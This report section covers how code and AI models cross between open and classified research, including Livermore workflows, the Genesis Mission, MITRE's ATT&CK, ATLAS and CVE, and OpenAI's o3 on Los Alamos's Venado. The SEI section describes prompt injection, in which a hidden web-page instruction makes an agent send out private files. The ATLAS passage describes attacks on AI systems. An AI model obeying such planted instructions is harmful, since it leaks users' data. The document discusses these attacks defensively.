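A program running at the Secret level may read unclassified files but not write to them. Public code can therefore be moved onto a classified network without breaking this rule, but moving anything from that network to an unclassified one requires an exception.

To bring code into a classified network, staff scan it for malicious software, get approval, and copy it across on a one-way link or on a disc that then stays inside. The check takes longer for a modern machine-learning library, which may depend on hundreds of other packages. Staff don't need to search the code for secrets because it came from the public side.

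A file made on a classified computer has to be treated as classified until a reviewer decides otherwise. The reviewer has to look for both obvious secrets and hidden ones, such as deleted text, a revealing file name or a pattern in a column of numbers. This is feasible for a one-page graph but very hard for a million lines of program output.

A neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, are practically impossible to check for classified information. Nobody can read them and tell what they encode, and researchers have repeatedly recovered passages of training text by prompting language models. Even proof that a network had memorized nothing might not be enough to clear it for release, because a network that accurately predicts how a weapon behaves reveals that behavior to anyone who can run it.

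### One method from start to finish

Suppose a postdoc and a staff scientist at Livermore want a neural network that predicts in seconds the outcome of a slow fluid simulation. They train it on Tuolumne, using simulations of laser experiments that others have already published. The laboratory reviews their paper and code and releases both. A university group tries the code, finds a mistake and sends a correction.

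The staff scientist, who has a Q clearance, carries the corrected code and the network's public weights to El Capitan, so training does not have to start from nothing. The classified machine has an older version of a library than the code needs. The scientist can wait for approval of the newer version or rewrite part of the program. The postdoc, who wrote most of the code, could do the rewrite fastest but is still waiting for a clearance.

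The scientist then retrains the network on classified weapon simulations, which makes the new weights Restricted Data. The network works well except near the boundary between two materials, where its predictions are badly wrong. The Livermore scientist can't post the failed case and ask for help, as an open researcher could, and has to look for a public problem that produces the same fault, perhaps a shock wave passing from one gas into another.

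If the fault also appears with the gases, the postdoc and the university group can work on it without knowing about the weapon, and their solution can move to the classified side by the same route as the original code. If the fault appears only with the classified data, a handful of cleared people have to solve it alone. How much the open side can help depends largely on how many of the project's problems have public equivalents. General faults in training methods often do, but faults that come from unusual materials or extreme conditions may not.

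Finally, the team writes a second paper about the solution, using the gases as its example. The reviewer has to agree that even the choice of problem reveals nothing classified. The paper can't include the results on the weapon simulations, so outsiders can't check whether the method worked on the problem that prompted it.

| Step | Where time goes | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the method on open data | Review of the first paper and code | Nothing |
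| Move it to the classified machine | Approval of newer libraries; waiting for the postdoc's clearance | Any record of how the classified machine uses it, until reviewed |
| Retrain it on Restricted Data | Few people can help | The training data and the new weights |
| Correct the fault | Search for a public problem with the same fault | The failed weapon predictions |
| Publish the correction | Second review, and rewriting around a public example | Results on the weapon simulations |

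Reviewers may eventually release the records of how the machine used the code. The training data, weights and weapon results can be released only if the government declassifies the underlying information. Declassifying nuclear weapons information can take decades, and by then the network would be mainly of historical interest.

### A secret version of open science

The laboratories have also tried to recreate the practices of open science within classified work. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" that grew up in the national laboratories during the Cold War, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. In Westwick's account, American scientists accepted secrecy as a pragmatic and patriotic adjustment to the times. His later book, *The National Labs* (reviewed in Hoddeson, 2004), covers six laboratories between 1947 and 1974,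 including Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge.

Scientists doing secret work copied useful parts of ordinary science. A weapons physicist could find readers through a classified journal and get criticism from another laboratory at a classified conference. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals in weapon design, so experts at each had a motive to find the other's mistakes. People who sat on several committees could carry news between sites otherwise separated by compartmentalization.

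But it could not admit people without clearances, and a secret paper did little for its author's reputation outside. The Los Alamos Study Group, an Albuquerque organization opposed to nuclear weapons work, has circulated an article in which many Los Alamos and Sandia scientists describe being cut off from mainstream research once they began classified projects. Some told of academics who refused to send them preprints, the copies of papers that scientists share before publication. Most said they regretted that their secret research had not advanced their disciplines. These are personal recollections, but the refusals suggest that classified work can also reduce scientists' access to open science.

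The classified weapon-design community, like the Manhattan Project, included most of the experts in its field, and almost nobody outside the laboratories could have improved its classified papers. A classified AI journal, however, would have far fewer qualified readers than a public one.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on November 24, 2025, is the largest current attempt to connect open and classified work. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*. The order itself, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, federal data, scientific AI models and automated laboratories. The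 platform must meet classification rules, but the order lets the secretary decide how. The order also told the secretary to try to demonstrate a first working capability within 270 days, by August 21, 2026.

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, lists the platform's planned features, including a way to work in "open, restricted, and classified environments" and to protect data and models at different classification levels. This could save time. In the Livermore example, the scientist would not have had to wait for a library if both sides had run the same approved software. But a shared platform cannot make weights trained on Restricted Data releasable, and people would still have to review what comes out.

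The department showed the Genesis Mission platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, 2026, about a month before the deadline. The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some in the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). It showed a single sign-on for laboratories, universities and companies, and a "Model Access Gateway" where users can choose an AI model and start work without a separate purchase. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge, which helped build the sign-on, called it both a technical and an administrative hurdle. These features would make open collaboration easier, but FedScoop's article doesn't mention moving work to a classified network.

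The NNSA has been building its classified part of the Genesis Mission separately. A week after the order, it asked companies and universities for ideas on classified AI development (NNSA, 2025). It then hired Amazon Web Services for a $10 million pilot in a classified cloud, according to federal spending records cited in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. In June 2026, it announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data that will house its first Genesis projects (NNSA, 2026). It has also presented Aires Tide, a test flight vehicle designed with AI, as a product of the mission (NNSA, 2026).

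Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, described his job as running "the dark side" of the Genesis Mission. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026), he compared AI to a river with industry in the fastest current, and warned that agencies that set up silos drift toward the bank. Restricted Data must be kept in a silo of some kind, so the practical aim is to update the classified side often enough to keep up.

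| Part of the mission | In place by late 2026 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 297 projects selected | Most of the results |
| Open platform | Sign-on and model access, shown on video | The complete platform |
| Classified side | An authorized NNSA cloud and a pilot project | First NNSA Genesis projects in that cloud |
| Connection between the two | A stated design goal | Shared infrastructure for open, restricted and classified work |
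| Computers | Existing machines, including El Capitan and Tuolumne | Full deployment of Mission and Vision, 2027 and 2028 |

The Department of Energy's *About the Genesis Mission* puts the combined power of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops, or 4,000 exaflops. That figure uses low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI, so it cannot be compared with El Capitan's 2.79 exaflops. The slides describe the platform as an instrument that will be the most powerful ever built "once complete".

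Most of the research that Genesis has announced looks like ordinary open science. The department published 26 national challenges in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026) and chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). In October the department added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million, on subjects including enzyme design and rugged microchips (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). There may be more classified work than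 this suggests, since the government would not announce all of it. The wider list of challenges from July does include faster design of weapons systems (Burt, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, 2026).

The department made its first investment, of more than $320 million, in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). The companies are contributing mainly computing time and access to their models. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, as Wilkinson reported in October (*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). These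 credits are worth less than cash to a laboratory that needs to hire people or clean up old data.

Reported participant numbers vary widely. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the mission, said in November that about 70 organizations belonged to its consortium. In July, Burt had put the membership at more than 340. The larger figure may include the institutions on the funded research teams, which FedScoop put at 342.

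Congress had not settled the mission's 2027 budget by late November. Both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. The department and its laboratories were running on temporary funding at 2026 levels until December 11. Gil said that money was limiting the mission's impact. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that he also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, the laboratories may get a better platform but lose some of the open research that their classified programs draw on.

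## How do MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute turn cleared work into public tools?

MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) do not design nuclear weapons, so the law makes less of their knowledge secret from the start. Much of what they release is information, such as catalogs of attacks, warnings about software flaws, and test data. When that information comes from secret work or a sensitive network, the institution has to prepare a version that people without clearances may receive. If this version is close enough to the original, outsiders can help with the problem without seeing the restricted material.

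### How MITRE catalogs attacks

MITRE's ATT&CK is a public catalog of how intruders behave when they attack computer networks. It grew out of a 2013 exercise at MITRE's site at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency (NSA) has its headquarters. One team attacked a set of computers and another defended them. Observers noticed that the attackers were not acting like real intruders, but there was no common vocabulary for telling them what to change, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. The observers turned to records of real attacks, and the exercise produced a basic Excel spreadsheet.

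MITRE ran these games on about 250 machines on its own working network, so its detection software had to find the attackers amid ordinary office use. In *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics*, Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017) thank an NSA research team for taking part in the experiments and helping to brainstorm ways to model threats. People from the classified side therefore influenced ATT&CK early on.

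The ATT&CK catalog, however, draws largely on publicly reported incidents, along with published research on new forms of attack, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) write in *MITRE ATT&CK*. Defenders and security companies send in what they have seen, and MITRE checks and organizes it.

ATT&CK sorts intruders' behavior by level of detail. A "tactic" is the intruder's immediate goal, a "technique" is a means of reaching it, and a "procedure" is the exact way someone carried it out. Suppose an intruder runs ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. The tactic is discovery, the technique is "System Network Configuration Discovery", and the command is the procedure. MITRE can publish an entry on the technique to warn defenders without naming the victim or revealing how anyone caught the intruder.

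For its public catalog, MITRE accepts non-public evidence that intruders use a technique, as long as public sources already show that the technique exists. That evidence could come from a company's private records or, in principle, a classified report. An analyst who has read such a report can help MITRE judge which techniques matter without disclosing its contents.

MITRE created the first version of the catalog in September 2013 and published the catalog in May 2015 with 96 techniques. By October 2026 it had 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business and government networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That version added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Cleared analysts can copy the catalog onto a classified network and use its labels in secret reports, so they benefit from outside contributions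 without revealing what they are working on.

ATT&CK gives a skewed picture of attacks because victims never publicly report most of the incidents they discover. It probably overrepresents techniques that intruders use against victims who disclose attacks, or that security companies like to write about. Unlike a private company, an agency can correct some of this skew with its own secret reports.

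MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other companies as a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. By May 2026 it held about 101 techniques under 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page for security staff. Two of the tactics have no equivalent in ATT&CK. One covers an attacker's access to the model, since someone who has the weights can do far more than someone who can only send it questions. The other covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target offline and practicing attacks on it.

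Companies run most AI systems and see most of the attacks on them, so MITRE needs their help. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks, with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now comes out monthly, which suits a field where a new kind of product can become popular within weeks. In February 2026, for example, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The center looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one may stop several attacks.

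Cunningham, who manages research at that center, used to work in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Former operators cannot describe their old missions, but they can use their sense of what a skilled intruder would try next in an open project. This movement of people may matter more than the release of documents, but it is very hard to measure because nobody can tell from a finished ATLAS entry whose experience each idea came from.

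In May 2024, MITRE also announced its Federal AI Sandbox, a $20 million Nvidia system with 256 processors where agencies can build and test AI. Agencies can use it through their existing contracts with MITRE's FFRDCs, without a separate purchase. The sandbox is large enough to adapt and test existing models, but AI companies train frontier models on clusters hundreds of times larger, so agencies still depend on those companies. MITRE separately tests the hacking skills of language models.

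### CVE and the danger of a single sponsor

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. For example, CVE-2023-4969 is a flaw in several makers' graphics processors. Before MITRE launched the list in 1999, security products used their own names for flaws, and customers could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same flaw. Hundreds of organizations, mostly software suppliers, now assign the numbers. MITRE runs the system, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for it.

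CVE's relationship with secret work is simpler than ATT&CK's. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw and keeps it for its own use, the flaw gets no CVE number until someone discloses it. Once a flaw is public, cleared and uncleared staff use the same number.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) quoted MITRE as saying that existing entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones after April 16. In its letter, MITRE predicted that national databases, security tools and emergency response would deteriorate. *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that CISA, which was facing deep cuts to its own budget and staff, extended the contract late on April 15. The extension was for 11 months.

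Others began preparing almost at once for the possible loss of MITRE's list. A member of CVE's advisory board announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to take over the work, and Luxembourg's computer emergency center launched a decentralized numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also started its own system. These alternatives reduce dependence on one American contract, but if users split among them, the same flaw could again have several names.

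The second funding deadline, in March 2026, passed without incident. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE appears to have moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said he saw less need for a takeover.

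The new contract makes CVE safer, but the program still depends on CISA, its only sponsor. Even CVE's board has not seen the terms. One member asked for the contract at several meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. The board mainly advises, while MITRE makes the final decisions. An open tool can thus have rather closed management, and the outsiders who supply much of its data have little say if the sponsor's priorities change.

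In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that a planned amendment to the annual defense bill would write CISA's role in the CVE program into law. That would make it harder for the agency to drop the program by accident. In August, officials cautioned that rigid rules could keep CVE from adapting, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

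CVE needs to adapt because AI is finding flaws faster than people can describe them. The program had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and about a week later CISA released a plan to improve their quality. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year, but the French technology site Clubic reported in November that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had already passed 100,000. Some experts doubted that CISA's plan would help. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), one said the plan ignored the biggest problem, the growing share of entries without a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a company's computers cannot automatically check whether the company uses the software.

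The program has also designed a six-month pilot in which AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a company to supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. The company may not number a flaw in the product of a supplier that assigns its own numbers. For other products, it must notify the supplier and wait 72 hours to see whether someone else assigns a number. The board discussed the pilot in August 2026 and asked a small group to look at duplicate findings and at who gets the credit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two companies that run similar models on the same popular software are likely to find many of the same flaws.

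### The Software Engineering Institute's response team

Since 1988, the SEI has worked to get security flaws fixed before criminals learn about them. That November, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center at the SEI. In 2023 the SEI added an AI Security Incident Response Team, which handles flaws in AI systems and the software around them.

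A typical case starts when an outside researcher reports a flaw. The team tries to reproduce it, identifies the affected suppliers, and tells them privately. CERT's normal policy is to publish after 45 days, even if a supplier has no fix, because an open-ended delay would remove the pressure to produce one. Unlike most classification, this secrecy has a planned end.

The security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, the graphics-processor flaw mentioned above, through CERT. Its researchers found that some processors did not clear a small area of memory between jobs, so a program could read what the previous one had left there. They used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user on the same machine. The flaw affected chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies. Trail of Bits contacted CERT in September 2023, and the two published the flaw in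 January 2024, well beyond the usual 45 days. The four chipmakers and the many companies that build on their chips needed time to respond.

LeftoverLocals was an ordinary bug with a cause that engineers could remove. Responsibility for many AI flaws is harder to assign. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an AI agent send out private files, the fault could lie with the model, the agent software or the customer who gave the agent access to the files. The developer may be able to make the attack less likely to work but not rule it out, so a response team has no clear point at which to call the problem fixed.

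The SEI's Pentagon work can help with such cases, because its staff see how military users deploy AI and which failures would hurt them most. But it can also make outsiders wary of reporting flaws, since they have to trust the SEI to use dangerous information for defense. In 2014, SEI researchers on a Pentagon-funded project unmasked some users of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. The FBI obtained information from the project by subpoena, as a federal judge confirmed in a 2016 criminal case, and Tor's developers accused the university of betraying security researchers' trust. The SEI had not misused flaw reports, but the case showed that a hybrid institution cannot always control how the government uses its research.

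### How MIT keeps Lincoln Laboratory separate

MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, at the Air Force's request, to develop a national air defense system. The laboratory is on Hanscom Air Force Base in Lexington, about a dozen miles from MIT's campus in Cambridge. Many of its employees do both classified and unclassified research, but MIT does no classified research on campus.

The arrangement survived a challenge during the Vietnam War. Protesters in 1969 demanded that MIT end its military research at Lincoln and at the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. MIT kept Lincoln but made the Instrumentation Laboratory independent in 1973, as the Draper Laboratory. In 2002 a faculty committee led by Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, reaffirmed the ban on classified work on campus and said that no student should need a clearance for thesis research.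 Professors can do classified work at Lincoln.

A physical boundary between the campus and Lincoln Laboratory protects the campus better than a rule about individual projects would. MIT can admit foreign students to any campus laboratory without checking for classified work nearby, and its research keeps the protection that federal policy gives to fundamental research. But most of MIT's AI professors and students never see Lincoln's classified problems. A Livermore scientist can do both classified and open work in the same week, while a Lincoln employee usually has to find a campus partner and turn the problem into one that the partner can work on.

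The Air Force and MIT created their AI Accelerator in 2019 to make such partnerships routine. The Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year. Eleven of its members joined Lincoln staff and campus researchers on the first teams. The work is unclassified, and the teams publish papers and release datasets and challenge problems that anyone can try.

One project concerns navigation without GPS, which an enemy can jam. Rocks in the earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so an aircraft with a good magnetic map can estimate its position from the field. But the aircraft's own metal and electrical equipment distort the reading. The team released measurements from survey flights in Canada and invited others to train neural networks that remove the distortion, so outsiders could work on the central problem with real data. In May 2023 the Air Force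 tested magnetic navigation in real time on a C-17 transport plane.

Lincoln also runs computers that people at the laboratory and on MIT's campus can use for unclassified work. The newest, TX-GAIN, went into service in 2025 at a data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, with more than 600 Nvidia processors and a peak speed of two exaflops in low-precision arithmetic. MIT called it the most powerful AI supercomputer at any American university. Its users, including the AI Accelerator, apply it to radar signals, weather, computer security and protein design. Like MITRE's sandbox, it is far too small to train a frontier model, but a campus student and a Lincoln engineer can run the same code on it without a clearance or a transfer between networks.

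### The intrusion data that taught the wrong lessons

In the late 1990s, DARPA wanted to compare programs that detect intruders by watching network traffic. A fair test needed recordings of normal traffic with known attacks mixed in. Real traffic from an Air Force base would have been ideal, but nobody could give it to outside researchers because it contained private messages and details of military networks. Removing everything sensitive would have been slow and might have failed.

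Lincoln's engineers studied traffic from Air Force bases and then built a small network that imitated it and appeared to have thousands of machines. Software simulated secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to other computers. The engineers also generated e-mail text from the word patterns of real messages after filtering out names. They launched attacks at recorded times so that they knew exactly which traffic was hostile. Because none of this was secret, MIT students could help create the attacks and write theses about them.

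The 1998 dataset had seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups took part in the first evaluation. At a rate of 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of attacks whose types were included in the training data, depending on the category. They missed about half of the new attacks in some of the most damaging categories. Lincoln repeated the evaluation in 1999, adding Windows machines and more attack types.

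Researchers adopted the data eagerly because they had almost nothing else. A version prepared for a 1999 data-mining contest, the KDD Cup, reduced the 1998 traffic to about five million records, each describing one connection with 41 measurements. Anyone with an ordinary computer could train a detector on it, and researchers published hundreds of papers doing so over the next two decades.

John McHugh, then at the SEI, published a detailed critique in 2000. Lincoln had said its background traffic resembled traffic from Air Force bases, but it had not published the statistics or the measures of similarity that would let others check. Real networks also carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as malformed messages from faulty software, which a detector may mistake for an attack. McHugh therefore saw no good reason to believe that the false-alarm rates would hold on a real network. He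 also questioned the mix of attacks and the scoring.

The background traffic matters so much because harmless connections vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, 10 of them are attacks, and a detector catches all 10. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless connections in a clean simulation, it raises about 100 false alarms, and 9% of its alarms are real. If messier traffic increases the error rate to one in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and only 1% of the alarms are real. The detector still catches every attack, but its operators would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

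McHugh mostly showed that Lincoln had not proved its data realistic. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology found specific faults in the 1999 data. Every internet packet carries a counter that each router along the way reduces by one. In Lincoln's recordings, some values of this counter appeared only in attacks, apparently because of how the engineers had set up the simulation. A program could thus "detect" intruders by checking one meaningless number. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more sensible reasons.

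In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of the training records in the KDD Cup version were duplicates, which rewarded programs for recognizing the most common attacks again and again. They released a cleaned version, but it still came from the same simulated network. Many researchers kept using one version or the other, partly so that readers could compare their results with those in older papers.

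The datasets were still useful. They gave the field its first common test, were used to train many students, and showed how badly the detectors of the time handled new attacks. Because the datasets were public, outsiders could find their faults and publish them, although this took years. But the critics could not make the most useful comparison, between the simulation and the Air Force traffic it was meant to imitate, because they did not have access to both.

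This case is discouraging for the offset share, *m*. A cleared team that adopted a detector from the open literature might have found that it worked poorly on a military network, because outside researchers had spent their effort on the quirks of a simulation. More data or more papers would not have helped much. Lincoln would have needed to keep testing the researchers' methods on real traffic and to tell them, in a form it could release, where the methods failed.

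MITRE avoided part of the problem with ATT&CK by testing on its own live network and publishing the methods without the traffic. The AI Accelerator avoids it by starting from measurements that were never secret, such as the survey flights in Canada. That works when the public problem is physically the same as the military one, as it is with magnetic fields. An office network in Cambridge, however, may be a poor guide to a classified one.

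## How do commercial AI models reach classified laboratory computers, and how late?

AI companies train the most capable models and usually keep the weights private. Livermore can copy public code onto El Capitan once its staff approve it, but it can't copy a model whose weights the developer hasn't released. Cleared researchers have to wait until the company supplies the weights or a cloud provider runs the model in a data center approved for classified information. The deployment lag is the time between a model's public release and its availability on a classified network.

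The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, said in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that, for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was "not in a leadership role".

### Venado, from agreement to use

Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024 as an unclassified machine but always planned to move it to a secure network. The computer has 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to AI. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the power grid.

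On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install its latest "o-series" models on Venado. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The laboratory would put Venado on a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". That wording allowed for a newer model, and OpenAI released one, o3, to the public on April 16.

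According to Vox, OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos in May with armed guards and o3's weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory was already announcing Venado's move. Mark Chadwick, one of its associate directors, said the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025).

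Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Chadwick spoke of the move in the past tense in early May, but Vox dates it to August and says scientists first used o3 for a wide range of other research. Both accounts could be right if the work began in May and took all summer.

On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified machine for researchers from all three NNSA laboratories. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but named only the "o-series". Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, also mentioned analyzing diagnostic data and designing experiments.

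Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." The heavy use suggests that cleared scientists had been missing a tool they wanted, though it doesn't prove that the model made anyone more productive.

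Venado's move cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason Los Alamos ordered Mission and Vision. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install a new AI computer for basic science in 2026, but under NNSA's later schedule, Vision may not be fully deployed until 2028. Researchers on unclassified projects may therefore wait two years or more for a full replacement, although they can use other machines in the meantime.

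### What it takes to install a model

Moving the files is the easy part. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The guards were there because a thief could give a rival the results of years of expensive work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the company's permission.

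The model then needs suitable hardware. Each of Venado's AI chips has roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so a one-terabyte model would have to be split across at least 10 of them, and users' conversations would take up more memory. Venado could hold many copies of a model that size and serve many people at once, but the chips running the model would be unavailable for simulations.

Besides its weights, a model needs separate programs to divide it among the chips, queue users' requests, and provide the chat window. AI companies write these programs for their own data centers, where engineers can watch for faults and correct them the same day. On an isolated network, the programs have to work without a connection to the company, and each correction has to pass the same checks as any other incoming code.

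Companies often use safety filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests, including questions about nuclear weapons that a weapons scientist may need to ask. The laboratory and the company therefore have to decide which filters to install, which to relax, and for whom. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, along with advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

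Finally, a government official must accept the risk of running the system and grant an "authority to operate". This can take longer than the engineering. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* reports that one team replaced an unclassified research network and obtained authorization for its replacement in seven months, a process that typically takes 18 to 24 months. A classified AI service raises harder questions than a new office network, though a laboratory can save time by adding the model to a machine that already has approval.

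Someone who uses a model through a company's website gets each new version automatically. Los Alamos has to repeat at least part of the work for each new version, because it comes with new weights, often needs new software, and may behave differently under the old filters.

### Who can see the prompts and answers

A conversation becomes classified when a scientist types classified information into the model. It stays on the laboratory's network, and OpenAI's ordinary staff cannot read it. An OpenAI employee with the right clearance could see it if the work required it, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its cleared researchers read users' prompts or only give general advice.

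A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it does not learn from the exchange unless someone trains it further. But the system may keep logs and may look up documents to help with its answers, so the laboratory has to protect both the logs and the documents. If staff retrained the weights on weapons data, OpenAI could not take those weights back.

Compartmentalization makes a shared service harder to run. If a Sandia engineer asks about a component and the system finds the answer in a Livermore document that the engineer has no need to know about, summarizing it would be a security violation. The software has to check each user's permissions before it retrieves a file, or the laboratory has to limit everyone to documents that all users may see. The second option is safer but makes the model less useful.

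Isolation also deprives the company of feedback. If o3 makes a subtle mistake about plutonium, the scientist can't send OpenAI the conversation, and the next model may make the same mistake. The company learns more about laboratory science from unclassified events. In the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session of early 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured comments, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). A physicist couldn't test a classified problem there, but could learn what the models were good at and later apply that knowledge on the classified side.

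The lack of visibility also makes it harder for a company to enforce its rules. A company that runs a model on its own servers can detect a forbidden use and cut off the customer. Once the weights are on an isolated government computer, the company has to rely on the contract and on whatever its cleared staff are allowed to see.

### How late was o3?

The table counts the days from each event to the announcement on August 28, 2025.

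| Event | Date in 2025 | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Los Alamos announce their agreement | January 30 | 210 |
| OpenAI releases o3 to the public | April 16 | 134 |
| The weights reach Los Alamos | May | 89 to 119 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 to the public | August 7 | 21 |

The deployment lag was therefore 134 days, or about four and a half months. The laboratory needed 210 days from the agreement to get its first model working, but OpenAI did not release o3 until 76 days into that period.

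The 134-day figure is an upper limit, because cleared scientists may have been using o3 before Los Alamos announced it. If Venado moved between networks in August, as Vox reports, classified use began 107 to 134 days after o3's public release. If the move was complete in May, classified use could have begun much earlier.

The o3 weights reached Los Alamos only 15 to 45 days after the model's release, so most of the lag came after delivery. The laboratory could have saved more time by having the classified network, software and approvals ready before the weights arrived than by speeding up delivery.

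OpenAI had released a better model than o3, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement, so cleared researchers started one generation behind ChatGPT users.

### Has the lag shrunk since?

No public account names a model newer than o3 on Venado. In December 2025 OpenAI said only that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" there, and in April 2026 Vox still named o3. If o3 was still the latest model installed in early December 2026, cleared scientists were using a model almost 20 months old.

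Los Alamos may well have upgraded without announcing it, since NNSA has little reason to tell foreign governments which tools its weapons designers use. Even if it has not, one known installation is not enough to show a trend.

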